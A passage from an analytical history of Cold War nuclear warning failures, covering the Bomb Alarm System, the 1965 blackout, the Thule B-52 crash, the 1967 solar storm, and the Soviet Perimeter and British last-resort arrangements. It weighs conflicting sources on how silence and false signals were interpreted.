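The same radar network had already produced a false detection on 5 October 1960, when the rising moon set off the highest alarm level at NORAD. According to Ray, the staff dismissed it because the computer predicted no impacts. In 1961 SAC had no comparable test for a blank display, although it knew more about where the data came from than its reaction suggests.

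### The motor, the switch and the B-52

Accounts differ on what failed at the meeting point. Fryklund wrote that the Pentagon would not disclose the exact cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single AT&T switch in Colorado. In a more detailed account, a motor overheated at a relay station and interrupted all the lines. The last two accounts could describe the same event, since an overheated motor might have disabled the switching equipment. In some retellings, a technician's error caused the failure, but this version has the weakest support because neither Fryklund nor the Union of Concerned Scientists mentions such an error.

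The difference matters more for preventing a repeat than for the lesson about shared lines. Better cooling would keep a motor from overheating, but only training or a change in procedure would stop a technician from disconnecting the wrong thing. Separating the lines protected SAC against both kinds of failure.

Some summaries also name too many radar stations. Fryklund correctly wrote of two, but *Threatening Coincidence*, a short web article from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (KAS), says SAC lost contact with three. Construction of the third, at Fylingdales in England, began only in late 1960, and its radars did not enter service until September 1963.

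The more important disagreement is over the role of a B-52 bomber circling near Thule. SAC kept some bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not destroy all of them on the ground, and this crew could talk to the radar station by radio. In the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, SAC called off the alert after the crew contacted the station. KAS goes further and credits this contact alone with averting a response.

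Fryklund does not mention a B-52. In his account, SAC learned that the radars were safe when its ordinary links came back. The two versions are compatible if the crew contacted Thule during those four minutes, or if the contact confirmed what SAC was already learning from its own lines. Officials may have left the aircraft out because its mission was secret. But they were eager to tell Fryklund about safeguards that had worked, and an aircraft that had settled the question would have been an excellent example.

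The B-52 crew may well have reported that Thule was intact, but there is little evidence that their report decided the outcome. The claim that it prevented a nuclear response is even weaker, because without the report the bombers would still have been on the ground, needing one order to take off and another to attack.

### A signal for a lost line

SAC could not tell from a silent telephone whether a bomb had hit the site at the other end. Western Union, the American telegraph company, had been designing a network to detect such attacks since 1959. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Atomic Bomb Alarm* dates the network's operation from 1961, with completion in 1962. According to the official command history, NORAD declared the Bomb Alarm System operational on 1 September 1962, after tests in August, which was too late to help Power in the 1961 blackout. The system had sensors at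 98 locations in the continental United States and at the Thule and Clear radars.

A nuclear explosion gives off two pulses of light and heat, a short one followed by a longer one. Photocells behind the sensor's glass lens responded only to that pattern, so that lightning or sunlight would not set off the sensor. The light reached the sensor almost instantly, but the blast took seconds to travel a few miles, which gave the sensor time to send its warning before it was destroyed.

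Technicians mounted the sensors on buildings and telegraph poles. Atlas Obscura's *In the 1960s, Telegraph Poles Were Equipped With Nuclear Bomb Alarms*, which draws on a 1963 article by the system's chief designer, describes three sensors in a triangle around each site, far enough apart for two to register an explosion that destroyed the third. Each sensor sent a steady tone over a commercial telephone or telegraph line to a nearby station to show that it was working. If the tone stopped, displays at military headquarters showed the loss in a separate colour.

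| Display | What the station received | What an operator could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The steady tone | The sensor and line were working, and the sensor had seen no nuclear flash |
| Yellow | No valid signal from the sensor | The sensor or its line had failed, for an unknown reason |
| Red | Two different tones in quick succession | The sensor had detected a nuclear flash |

Yellow let an operator report that a sensor was out of contact without guessing at the cause. With only green and red, the designers would have had to show a dead line either as green, which would have hidden the loss of the sensor, or as red, which would have made every broken cable look like a nuclear explosion.

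If the system had been working in November 1961 and its signals had reached SAC by lines that bypassed the failed relay point, a green display for Thule would have shown at once that the radar station had not suffered a nuclear attack. If the alarm lines had also run through the relay point, the display for Thule would have turned yellow, and SAC would have known only that it had lost another channel.

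An attack could also turn the display yellow. A saboteur or a conventional bomb could cut the line, and an explosion elsewhere might destroy part of the commercial network that the alarms used. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force lists that dependence as one of the system's drawbacks. Yellow was valuable because it kept an unexplained loss from being reported as a nuclear explosion. This worked only if a failed sensor, line or power supply could never turn the display red.

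### The power failure of November 1965

On 9 November 1965, the system encountered a large power failure that was not caused by an attack. A protective relay at the Sir Adam Beck power station in Canada mistakenly registered an overload, and the resulting failures spread through the connected electricity grid. Within ten minutes, 80,000 square miles across the northeastern United States and parts of Canada lost electricity, according to EBSCO's *Power Failure of 1965*. More than 600,000 people were stuck on underground trains.

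All the bomb alarms that lost contact in that area should have turned yellow, but two of them, in different cities, reportedly turned red because of circuit errors. Nuclear explosions would have explained both the red displays and the loss of power. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, the civilian agency that prepared the federal government for national emergencies, went on full alert, but the military apparently did not.

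This story is plausible but thinly documented. It appears in later lists of nuclear mishaps, which rely heavily on *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by the political scientist Scott Sagan, and the usual version identifies neither the cities nor the exact fault. The alarms were certainly in use. NORAD (1966) counted 99 areas with sensors, 12 display facilities and six master control centres at the start of the following year. Records from the weeks after the blackout would be the best way to check the rest of the story. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Investigation of Northeast Power Failure* (1965), which opened on 15 December, included a Defense Department witness and an industry committee's report on how the failure affected communications.

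If the account is right, the power failure caused both red displays, so their agreement was much weaker evidence of an attack than it seemed. Two red displays were more misleading than one would have been. A single one looks like a faulty alarm, but a second in another city looks like independent confirmation, particularly when the lights have gone out across the region.

A wiring error of this kind can stay hidden for years. Suppose, for illustration, that one alarm in 15 had a fault that turned its display red whenever it lost power. In ordinary service these alarms would show green, so an inspector watching only the board would see nothing wrong. A blackout that cut power to 30 alarms would produce two false reds on average. Engineers could find such faults by cutting the power to each alarm and checking that it turned yellow. Testing the sensor with an artificial flash would not reveal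 them, because the detection circuit might still work.

An operator who saw the two reds could have first checked the other sensors around the same cities. Each site had three sensors, placed so that one explosion should normally register on at least two. One red and two yellows would suggest a circuit fault, though a nuclear blast that cut some lines early might look similar.

Sensors that measured several different physical effects would have provided better evidence. In 1962 the Air Force had ordered a prototype for the Washington area that combined optical, seismic and electromagnetic sensors. According to NORAD, it was to have four sensor sites, in Pennsylvania, Virginia, Maryland and West Virginia. A power cut might disable all three kinds of sensor, but it would be unlikely to produce false readings of a flash, a tremor and an electromagnetic pulse in the right order.

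The military may have stayed calm in 1965 because it could also see data from the warning radars. By then BMEWS had three stations, and a missile attack on northeastern cities should have appeared on at least one of them, unless the missiles came from submarines. The civilian centre might not have had this data. If so, sending it there quickly would have helped more than improving the alarms.

### The bomber that watched the radar

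In 1968 SAC still had a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule. On 21 January a fire broke out on board. The pilot tried to reach the base for an emergency landing, but the fire got worse and the crew bailed out before they could contact SAC headquarters. The empty aircraft flew over the base and hit the sea ice about seven miles offshore. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

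In a 2002 post on a website about Cold War communications, Wentworth retells a story he heard from a late friend who had worked in the building where the submarine cable came ashore. According to the story, the crashing aircraft hit the Bomb Alarm cable, the system falsely reported a nuclear detonation, and SAC went to a higher state of alert until communications returned.

The story is unconfirmed, and parts of it fit badly with other evidence. It is not obvious how an aircraft that crashed seven miles away could have cut a cable at the base. A cut cable should also have turned the display yellow rather than red, although the 1965 episode suggests that circuits did not always behave as designed. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force and Atlas Obscura both say the system stopped operating in 1967, the year before the crash.

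The closure date leaves the matter slightly open. NORAD (1967) still listed the system among its forces on 1 January 1967, with sensors in 99 areas. Standard accounts of the crash also treat the alarm at Thule as working in January 1968. Sensors at the radar stations may have stayed in use longer than those in American cities, or one of the dates may be wrong. Either way, a second-hand recollection published 34 years later is too weak to establish that a false alert took place.

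Sagan used the crash in *The Limits of Safety* to make an argument about redundancy, the practice of adding backups. Headquarters could check whether Thule had survived by using the direct communication links, looking at the bomb alarm, or asking the B-52 crew to radio the station. The aircraft seemed a sensible addition because a fault in a Colorado relay station could not cut off its communications.

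But the aircraft that SAC relied on to investigate a silent radar flew close to the station with a heavy load of fuel and nuclear weapons. If it had crashed on the station, it could have destroyed the direct links and removed the airborne check at the same moment. If one of its bombs had also produced a nuclear explosion, the alarm would have turned red, correctly reporting a detonation. Headquarters would then have had two silent channels and a report of a detonation, all consistent with a Soviet strike on Thule.

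Officials in Washington would have been especially unlikely to suspect an accident, because they may not have known that an American hydrogen bomb was in the area. The map of airborne-alert routes that the president had approved apparently showed no flight near Thule, because SAC had changed the route without telling the White House.

This outcome was unlikely. It required a crash close enough to disable the station, and the full version also required a nuclear explosion. The bombs' designers had tried to prevent one, but they reportedly could not yet guarantee that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosives would never cause it. The radars at Clear and Fylingdales would still have been scanning for missiles. A commander who saw no missiles on either radar, and no damage anywhere else, would have had good reason to wait.

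The alarm would also have helped to distinguish some of the possible accidents. If the B-52 had struck the station without a nuclear explosion, the broken alarm line should have shown yellow. Headquarters would then have lost three channels but received no report of a bomb. If the alarm system had already closed by then, headquarters would not have had this useful yellow display or the misleading red one.

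These points lower the estimated risk, but they don't remove Sagan's objection that SAC had counted the aircraft as a safeguard and overlooked the new accident it made possible. The United States ended its airborne alert the day after the crash, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. An unarmed aircraft with the same radio could have checked on Thule without bringing hydrogen bombs near it, though it too could have crashed into the radar.

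## The solar storm of May 1967

On 23 May 1967, eight months before the B-52 crashed near Thule, a burst of solar radio noise swamped the receivers of all three missile-warning radars at once. Commanders suspected Soviet jamming, and SAC prepared extra nuclear bombers for take-off. Unlike in 1961, the lines to headquarters kept working, so the radar sites could still report, but the noise would have hidden an incoming missile.

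Most of the public evidence comes from *The May 1967 great storm and radio disruption event* (2016), by Knipp, Ramsay and colleagues. Several of them were retired officers of the US Air Force's Air Weather Service, which forecast solar activity as well as weather.

### How the Sun blinded the radars

On 23 May, a large group of sunspots that had turned towards the Earth a few days earlier produced three flares, or bursts of radiation, at about 18:17, 18:46 and 19:53 Universal Time. The third flare produced by far the largest burst of radio noise. An observatory at Sagamore Hill, Massachusetts, recorded a peak of 373,000 solar flux units at 606 MHz, the highest level measured up to then. One unit is 10⁻²² watts per square metre for each hertz of bandwidth.

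A radar sends out a pulse and detects the echo. The echo from a missile thousands of kilometres away is extremely faint, so the receiver has to be very sensitive. It also picks up any other radio energy at its frequency, which was 440 MHz for the warning radars. When noise at that frequency is much stronger than the echoes, the receiver can no longer pick them out.

According to Ray, the search antennas at Thule and Clear were 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. By a rough calculation, one of these antennas pointing at the Sun would have collected more than ten million times as much noise as a receiver at room temperature generates by itself. This assumes that the burst was as strong at 440 MHz as at 606 MHz, and that the receiver took in a quarter of the energy falling on the antenna.

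Solar noise could interfere with the receiver even when the antenna was not pointed at the Sun, because every antenna remains slightly sensitive in some directions outside its main beam, called side lobes. Through a side lobe 10,000 times less sensitive than the main beam, the solar noise would still have been more than 1,000 times the receiver's own noise.

Knipp and colleagues think the noise entered through both the main beam and the side lobes, and they describe the Thule radar as particularly well aligned with the Sun. Side lobes may have mattered more at Thule than that description suggests. Based on Thule's latitude and the date, the Sun was about 30 degrees above the horizon during the two strongest flares, while the search radars' beams pointed at 3.5 and 7 degrees.

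Nobody measured solar noise at 440 MHz that day, but Knipp and colleagues call extreme noise at that frequency virtually certain. This is reasonable because observatories recorded extreme levels at higher and lower frequencies.

### An indicator that could not name the jammer

The Air Force had prepared for jamming. After tests in the summer of 1961, it gave each radar site a noise monitor, a test-target generator and a jamming simulator, according to Ray. Technicians installed and tested this equipment between December 1961 and May 1962. A larger set of protective changes was due to be finished in 1966. General Electric also had a contract to study whether the radars could cancel signals arriving through their side lobes.

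The radar data displayed at NORAD, nearly all of which also went to SAC and the Pentagon, included indications of jamming.

A noise monitor can show that there is too much energy at the radar's frequency. That energy could come from a Soviet transmitter, an American one, faulty equipment or the Sun. The staff had already seen harmless interference in the network's first months, when passing vehicles and signal generators used for maintenance caused false missile reports. Calling such a reading "jamming" adds a claim about somebody's purpose that the monitor has no means of checking. (Comparing signal strength with lost packets, as in the wireless tests described earlier, would not help either, because solar noise also arrives as strong energy on top of the wanted signal.)

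The radars in Alaska, Greenland and England all went wrong together, which made an attack seem more likely because no shared cable or power supply could explain it. Either a coordinated enemy or the Sun could have disrupted all three, since they used the same frequency and were in daylight. Radar operators in the Second World War had already mistaken solar noise for enemy jamming.

### The forecasters in Cheyenne Mountain

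The Air Weather Service opened its Solar Forecast Center in autumn 1965 with one forecaster and one observer. By May 1967 the center operated around the clock inside NORAD's underground complex at Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, close to the decision-makers. Pratt (2017), in *Benchmarks*, reports that the duty forecaster, Arnold Snyder, had warned at the morning briefing that the sunspots could interfere with communications. Observatories at Sagamore Hill and at Sacramento Peak, New Mexico, reported the flares as they happened.

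Snyder later described the crucial exchange in *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), an American Geophysical Union press release. A colleague who forecast ordinary weather told him that the NORAD command post had asked about solar activity. Snyder replied, "Yes, half the sun has blown away," and then gave the details more calmly. NORAD also learned that all three radar sites were in sunlight. The apparent jamming faded along with the solar noise.

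The fading of the noise was the best evidence that it came from the Sun, because a Soviet transmitter would have had no reason to follow the Sun's output, but this evidence was also the slowest to arrive. The timing of the burst and the position of the Sun were available within minutes, but they could not rule out enemy jamming that happened to coincide with a flare. The network's tracking radars could turn in any direction, so their crews could have checked whether the noise was strongest towards the Sun. The Bomb Alarm System could have ruled out a nuclear explosion at the radar stations, but not jamming before one.

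According to Pratt, commanders were confident of the solar explanation within an hour of the radar blackout. Though fast for a diagnosis, this was slow compared with the 15 minutes of warning that the radar network provided. Some bomber crews had probably begun to move before the explanation reached them. Observatories could not have warned of the burst itself, because its radio waves reached the Earth at the same time as the light from the flare. The morning briefing was still useful because NORAD learned from it that innocent interference was more likely than usual that day.

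Other headquarters lacked this information. Knipp and colleagues quote a 1995 presentation by Citrone, based on Air Weather Service documents from the early 1980s. It states that NORAD received the solar information in real time but that outside agencies, which it does not name, "made uninformed decisions". SAC is an obvious candidate, since it shared NORAD's warning data but could act on it independently. Computers could send a jamming indication to SAC's headquarters in Omaha within seconds, but somebody had to pass on the explanation.

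### How close the bombers came to taking off

SAC practised its alerts in stages. Crews ran to their aircraft, then started the engines, then taxied to the runway, and took off only in the rarest exercises. In 1967 the additional bombers apparently did not take off. Knipp told Pratt that at least a few crews went to their aircraft and that some seem to have reached the runway, but no detailed accounts from individual bases exist.

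The evidence is much better for the Sun's behaviour than for the commanders' decisions.

| Claim | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| The Sun emitted record radio noise | Measurements made that day | Firm |
| The noise disturbed the warning radars | Service documents from the early 1980s, participants' accounts and the Sun's position | Strong, despite the lack of a measurement at 440 MHz |
| Commanders suspected Soviet jamming | Participants' accounts published in 2016 | Plausible, but without an order or log from the day |
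| SAC prepared additional bombers | Participants' accounts and online tributes to the forecasters' commander, who died in 2015 | Plausible, but the number of aircraft is unknown |
| The forecasters' report kept the bombers on the ground | The same accounts, plus the documents on NORAD's real-time information | Likely to have helped, but the commanders' reasons are unrecorded |

Retired members of a service have an interest in showing that it prevented a disaster. Their account may still be true, and documents from the early 1980s support part of it, but the same service wrote those documents more than a decade after the event. It is also unclear how far up the reports went. Knipp infers from a phrase about decisions at the highest levels of government that they reached the Pentagon and possibly President Johnson.

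The claim that war was near goes further than this evidence. The American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* credits the forecasters with helping to avoid a potential nuclear exchange. It also says that commanders considered jamming these radars an act of war, whereas the scientific paper says "a potential act of war". But the publicists did not invent the dramatic reading, since the paper's own abstract describes the storm as nearly one with "ultimate societal impact".

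Knipp and colleagues argue that a mass take-off of bombers would have provoked the Soviet Union and been hard to reverse. The storm was disrupting the radio links SAC needed to recall the bombers, and the crews had been trained to complete the mission unless clearly recalled.

The second part of that argument fits poorly with the fail-safe rule of 1961, under which airborne bombers turned back unless ordered on. If the rule still applied in 1967, bombers that lost radio contact would have turned back, and the danger that Knipp and colleagues describe would have arisen only after the crews had received an order to attack. The false alarm was serious, but the aircraft had not taken off, and a nuclear strike would have required at least two more orders. It is much harder to judge how the Soviet Union would have reacted to a mass take-off.

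### Dazzled satellites in 1975

A similar dispute arose over American satellites that detected missile launches by their heat. On 18 October 1975, an intense infrared source in the western Soviet Union illuminated the sensors of one of them over the Indian Ocean. Aviation Week (1975) reported suspicions that the Soviets were testing ground-based lasers to blind such satellites.

Arms Control Wonk's *Blinding Satellites* (2004) reproduces the magazine's details. The source was 10 to 1,000 times as intense as a missile launch. The magazine reported five such incidents, one lasting more than four hours, and no known permanent damage. On 17 and 18 November, two other satellites had similar trouble with their horizon sensors while passing over the Soviet Union.

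Many people in the Defense Department first suspected lasers. Donald Rumsfeld, the new secretary of defense, then played down that explanation, and the Pentagon released background material that linked the incidents to broken gas pipelines. A huge gas fire easily dazzles a satellite built to detect a distant rocket flame. The Christian Science Monitor's *US laser mirrors to Moscow* later described a pipeline fire as the widely believed cause of the October incident.

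A fire accounts well for four hours of continuous radiation, which would have been very difficult for a laser weapon to produce in 1975. However, the published extracts do not give the places and times of the pipeline breaks, which would have been the obvious way to check this explanation. It is also less secure for the November incidents, which involved different sensors on different satellites.

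Some officials continued to believe that the Soviets led in beam weapons. According to Pike's *The Death-Beam Gap* (1992), Major General George Keegan, the head of Air Force intelligence, had tried since 1975 to convince his colleagues of this, and he took his case to the public after retiring in January 1977. His campaign was about beam weapons in general, so it adds little evidence about the satellites.

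Unnamed sources later told UPI (1988) that the Soviets had carried out real laser attacks on American satellites, and that the United States had recently begun installing laser warning receivers. If they were right, suspecting a laser in 1975 was not foolish, though later attacks do not show that the 1975 incidents were attacks. Such a receiver can identify the cause more precisely than the radars' noise monitors could, because laser light is concentrated in a narrow range of wavelengths and light from a fire is not. But it cannot show whether anyone meant to disable the satellite.

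### Solar data in military warning centres

The 1967 storm helped persuade the Pentagon to expand its solar forecasting. In 1973 the Air Force moved the forecast centre to Offutt Air Force Base, SAC's home near Omaha, mainly to use the larger computers there. By 2016 the Air Force was monitoring solar radio noise at eight fixed frequencies from sites in Australia, Italy, Massachusetts and Hawaii. Two of those frequencies, 410 and 610 MHz, are on either side of the 440 MHz that the old radars used.

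Air Force records quoted by Knipp and colleagues show how the centres used such data. On 15 July 2002, forecasters saw a strong flare with several radio bursts and warned a space operations unit. A NORAD radar site confirmed that it had "painted multiple inbounds", meaning solar interference had produced false incoming targets. After flares in December 2006, operators recorded five moderate to severe effects on communications and one on a radar site.

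In the 2002 case, people warned other people. These records do not show whether any radar or weapon software automatically checks solar data before it labels interference as hostile. Such a check would compare the time of the interference with live measurements of solar noise, and its direction with the position of the Sun.

Choosing the right measurements is harder. The X-rays from the 1967 flares reached only the third of five levels on the scale American forecasters now use, even though the radio noise set records. Solar radio bursts have no standard scale because their effects depend so heavily on the equipment. In the Swedish case of 2015, most of the Air Force's radio readings showed little sign of an exceptional burst. Software that relied on X-rays, or on the wrong radio frequency, could mistakenly rule out the Sun and make an attack look more likely.

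The solar data can also go missing. If an observatory's line fails during a burst, the software should record the solar noise as unknown, not zero. Even an accurate reading of zero would rule out only the Sun, so it should never be enough to classify interference as an attack. A strong match with the Sun is a good reason to hold fire, but an enemy could launch missiles during a solar burst. The blinded radar would not detect them, so the crew would still need a sensor that works at another frequency or does not use radio.

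## Perimeter and other plans for retaliation when headquarters falls silent

In 1961 an American headquarters lost contact with its radars, and in 1967 the radars themselves were blinded. Soviet planners feared instead that missile crews would lose contact with the headquarters that had to order them to fire. A few warheads on Moscow might kill the country's leaders and cut their communications before they decided whether to retaliate, leaving thousands of missiles without a launch order. To prevent this, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which reportedly entered service in January 1985. It is the usual example of a fail-deadly system, because the loss of headquarters is one of its conditions for retaliation.

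### From a crisis to a launch order

The clearest recent account of the procedure comes from Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, describes the equipment. Barrett, in *False Alarms, True Dangers?*, a RAND study of how nuclear war could start by mistake, lists the sensors. Together they give roughly this sequence:

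1. In peacetime the missile forces physically cannot carry out a launch order. In a crisis, or after a missile warning, the political and military leaders confer and send a preliminary command, which opens the channels that could carry such an order. It also authorises at least one reserve command post to give the order if the leaders are gone.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on home territory by measuring light, radioactivity, shaking of the ground and air pressure.
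3. The reserve post monitors its links to the General Staff, the highest military headquarters. While the leaders survive and can communicate, the decision stays with them.
4. If the sensors have detected explosions and the links are dead, the reserve post can issue a launch order.
5. A buried low-frequency antenna sends the order to command rockets as far as 600 miles away. These carry radio transmitters instead of warheads, and they broadcast the order for about 30 minutes as they fly over the missile fields.
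6. The missiles that receive it launch without any action by their local crews.

The leaders send the preliminary command from portable terminals, the "nuclear briefcases". In a paper for the Nautilus Institute, Ryabikhin names the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff as the holders.

Valery Yarynich, a Soviet officer who had helped to develop Perimeter, described a further safeguard to Wired in 2009. If the sensors detected an explosion but a link to the General Staff still worked, the system would shut itself down after 15 minutes to an hour without further signs of attack, on the assumption that someone in authority was alive. The working link was in effect a heartbeat signal from the leadership, and this timeout led to shutdown rather than retaliation.

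The Soviet Union tested the last steps on 13 November 1984. According to Blair, the General Staff sent the activating message from a simulated war room in Leningrad to a radio station near Moscow, which sent a launch order to a rocket at the Kapustin Yar test site. In flight, the rocket relayed the order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. To American intelligence, the test looked like an unremarkable pair of launches 40 minutes apart. It showed that an order could reach a missile by this route, but it did not cover how anyone would decide to send the order.

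### Whether anyone decides

Blair wrote that only a small team had to be present in the bunker, to carry out "certain mechanical procedures". On his account, the team would have little to decide. Yarynich said that launch authority would pass to whoever was on duty there. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes three duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker who would have to decide for themselves.

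| Account | What the people in the bunker do | How automatic the system is |
|---|---|---|
| Blair | Carry out mechanical steps | Equipment forms and sends the launch order |
| Yarynich | Receive launch authority once the conditions hold | Equipment checks the conditions and hands over the decision |
| Hoffman | Decide whether to launch the command rockets | Planners considered a fully automatic version and thought it crazy |
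| Podvig | Assess the situation, with an unknown degree of freedom | Officials discussed an automatic mode in the 1980s but never operated it |

Part of the disagreement is about what "automatic" means. In the comments under *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), a post on his website, Podvig accepts that individual missiles could launch without their regimental crews, but says this has little or nothing to do with an automatic decision to retaliate. He uses the name Perimeter only for the rockets that carry the order. So the equipment could have been as automated as Blair's sources said, with a person still deciding whether to start it.

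The post also quotes the best document on the question, a 1985 complaint by Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Communist Party department in charge of military industry. He wrote that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system". Under the proposal, the leaders would have activated the system in a crisis and told the adversary that they had done so. Given his position, Belyakov would hardly have written this if such a system had just entered service. His complaint doesn't rule out a later system, but Podvig reports that the idea lacked support in the leadership.

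Soviet officials gave conflicting accounts of the system when an American contractor interviewed them in the early 1990s. General Varfolomey Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the missile forces, said that it would launch every missile automatically even if all the commanders were dead. Viktor Surikov, who had helped run a missile research institute, said that engineers had designed an automatic trigger but that Marshal Akhromeyev had rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

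The later accounts agree more closely, but they are not independent. Podvig cites Yarynich's 2003 book for the reserve post's conditions, and Hoffman interviewed Yarynich. The 1985 document did not come from Yarynich, however, and it supports the same conclusion. A person would probably have made the final decision, though it is unclear how much that person could have weighed it.

Perimeter's present state is harder to establish. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was in operation. *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates a November 2018 report by the Russian news agency Interfax-AVN that Russia had modernised the system. Two years later President Putin told officials to keep upgrading nuclear command and control "no matter how modern and advanced they may be today", according to The Moscow Times (2020).

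All of these officials had an interest in making retaliation look certain, and none explained how the decision to retaliate is now made. In 2025 the former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the Dead Hand in a social-media quarrel with Donald Trump, who then announced he was repositioning two submarines. Podvig thinks the basic Soviet procedure probably survives because the reasons for it haven't changed, though some details may differ.

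### Why silence alone should not be enough

The published accounts agree closely enough for the logic to fit on one line:

launch order = A ∧ E ∧ L ∧ H

The symbol ∧ means "and". A stands for activation by the leaders, E for nuclear explosions detected on home territory, L for the loss of the leadership and the General Staff, and H for a human decision to launch. A fully automatic version would omit H but still require the other three conditions to be true before an order followed. A dead communications line makes only L look true, so silence should not produce an order on an ordinary day or in a crisis without explosions.

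That protection matters because innocent silences do happen in nuclear command systems. According to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Strategic Command and Control*, Russia's central command system periodically went into a "loss of regime" mode, in which it could not send commands, while its equipment was falling into disrepair. This mode is a fail-safe response to a fault, but a reserve post waiting to hear from the centre might struggle to tell it from the centre's destruction.

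L also goes beyond what the equipment can show. Podvig writes that the reserve post would have to establish that the leaders and the General Staff's central command post had been lost. A crew in a sealed bunker may have no evidence of either except that nobody answers on any channel.

The explosion sensors therefore have to supply most of the evidence, and they can do so only if they don't fail together with the links. Suppose, for illustration, that in any hour of a crisis the sensors have one chance in 100,000 of falsely reporting an explosion, and the links have one chance in 10,000 of all failing without an attack. If these failures are independent, they coincide in one hour in a billion. Now suppose that one false report in 100 comes from a fault that also cuts the links, such as a power surge in the bunker. The two failures then coincide in about one hour in ten million, a hundred times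 as often.

In 1965, one power failure reportedly caused both silence and false reports of explosions, which appeared as two red bomb alarms. A fail-deadly system with the same wiring error would have treated the silence and the false reports as two separate conditions for retaliation. How Perimeter treats a sensor that goes silent is not public.

Even if the sensors work perfectly, a single real explosion unrelated to an American attack could make E true and also destroy the lines to the General Staff. Slate asked whether an accident or a terrorist bomb might set off the system this way, and Barrett worked through a scenario. Two days after Russia activates Perimeter, terrorists detonate one nuclear weapon near Washington and another in the Moscow region. The official in the bunker feels the Moscow blast and sees that the links have gone down, but knows nothing about Washington. His console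 shows that every sign of a nuclear attack is present and that he can launch within the next hour.

Barrett also includes an attack by a third country, such as China, and a meteorite. The third country is the greater worry, since it might well strike command links and military targets together. About eight asteroids a year explode over the Earth with the energy of at least 1,000 tons of TNT, and in 1990 American satellites registered one over the Pacific as a possible nuclear explosion. But the danger from a meteorite is remote, because if these explosions are spread evenly over the globe, one will occur within 100 kilometres of Moscow about once in 2,000 years. It would also have to happen while Perimeter was active, and either cut the command links or coincide with their loss.

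The risk of a false trigger depends heavily on how many explosions the system requires. Barrett says one detonation near a command post is enough, while Podvig writes of explosions in the plural. A strike meant to prevent retaliation would have to hit many command posts and missile fields, so a rule requiring detonations at several distant sites would still detect it while excluding most terrorist bombs and nearly all meteorites. The rule would also exclude a small attack that happened to kill the leadership, and the system's designers might not have accepted that.

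### A reason to wait

The argument for such a system is that it makes a leader less likely to launch on a false warning. Suppose a satellite warning gives the Soviet leader a few minutes before American missiles could land. Without a backup, he may think he must fire at once or lose the power to retaliate. With Perimeter, he can activate the system and wait, because someone else can still give the order if Moscow is destroyed. If no explosions follow, no missiles are launched.

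In the earlier formula for when to act, Perimeter reduces the harm of waiting through a real attack. Suppose that launching on a false alarm does 1,000 units of harm and that waiting through a real attack without a backup does 250. The leader should then launch if he thinks the probability of an attack is above 80%. If the backup cuts the harm of waiting to 10 units, the threshold rises to about 99%, and no report from a single warning system should make him that confident.

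Podvig explains that Soviet radars stood on Soviet territory and would have detected missiles too late for a considered decision. Soviet planners therefore preferred to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Planners who could accept such losses had little reason to fire on a doubtful warning, as long as the order to retaliate could still reach the surviving launchers.

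This also helps to explain why Perimeter was kept secret. A doomsday machine cannot deter an enemy who has never heard of it, but Barrett suggests that Perimeter may have been meant mainly to reassure the Soviets themselves. Generals who trusted it would feel less need to strike first or to launch on warning.

The system can restrain a leader, though, only if he and his own officers believe that it works. It also encourages him to issue a preliminary command that he might otherwise avoid. Podvig notes that the threshold for this command was not prohibitively high, because it was not a launch order. That makes sense while the leader is alive to give the next order. But if he arms the reserve post on a doubtful warning, condition A is true for as long as the alarm lasts, and a single explosion and a cut line could make the other two conditions, which are automatic, look true as well.

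The final judgement would then fall to the people with the least information. Gennady Khromov told Podvig in an interview that Soviet leaders might not have answered a single missile, or even a single detonation, because they could have taken it for an accident. Those leaders would have had early-warning data and perhaps a line to Washington. The bunker crew might have neither, and could easily treat its own isolation as further proof of attack. An American cyberattack on Russian command links during a crisis would increase this risk, and Barrett argues that merely knowing about such cyberweapons could lead the crew to read an innocent outage as the start of a nuclear strike.

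Nor could anyone call back the missiles after a mistake, as SAC could have called back its bombers in 1961.

Perimeter was probably safer than relying on a leader ready to launch on a satellite warning, provided that it stayed off in quiet times and kept a person involved in the last step. Compared with waiting for surviving leaders to give the order, though, it added a way for nuclear war to begin by mistake.

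### Letters for submarine commanders

Britain handles the same problem with letters. Each new prime minister writes privately to the commanders of the four submarines that carry the country's nuclear missiles, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Each letter stays in a safe on board, and when the prime minister leaves office the navy destroys it unread. The reported choices are to retaliate, not to retaliate, to place the submarine under an ally's command, or to let the commander decide.

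A commander may open the letter only after concluding that the British state no longer exists, and the exact procedure is secret. In the best-known account, the historian Peter Hennessy, who has interviewed many of the officials and ministers involved, reports that one check is whether BBC Radio 4, the national speech station, is still broadcasting. Longer lists of tests circulate, some with precise waiting times, but they are much less well sourced.

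The radio check is sensible because a civilian station uses different transmitters from the navy's, so a fault at a naval site should not silence both. But the submarine might receive both through the same damaged aerial. A commander could test for this by tuning to a French or Norwegian station. If that station was silent too, the fault could well be on board.

The commander of a hidden submarine also loses very little by waiting, because the missiles remain safe while the crew listens for another day or week. Most innocent outages would end before anyone opened the safe. Silence doesn't determine the outcome in the British arrangement either, because it leads the commander to a decision the prime minister has already made, which may be to do nothing.

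### The American proposal and its critics

The United States has had a human counterpart to Perimeter. Blair wrote in 1993 that American commanders had traditionally held authority to order nuclear retaliation if they lost communications with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear detonations on American soil. These conditions match Perimeter's L and E, but senior officers rather than a bunker crew supply H. The arrangements had existed in some form from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s, and he presumed they continued.

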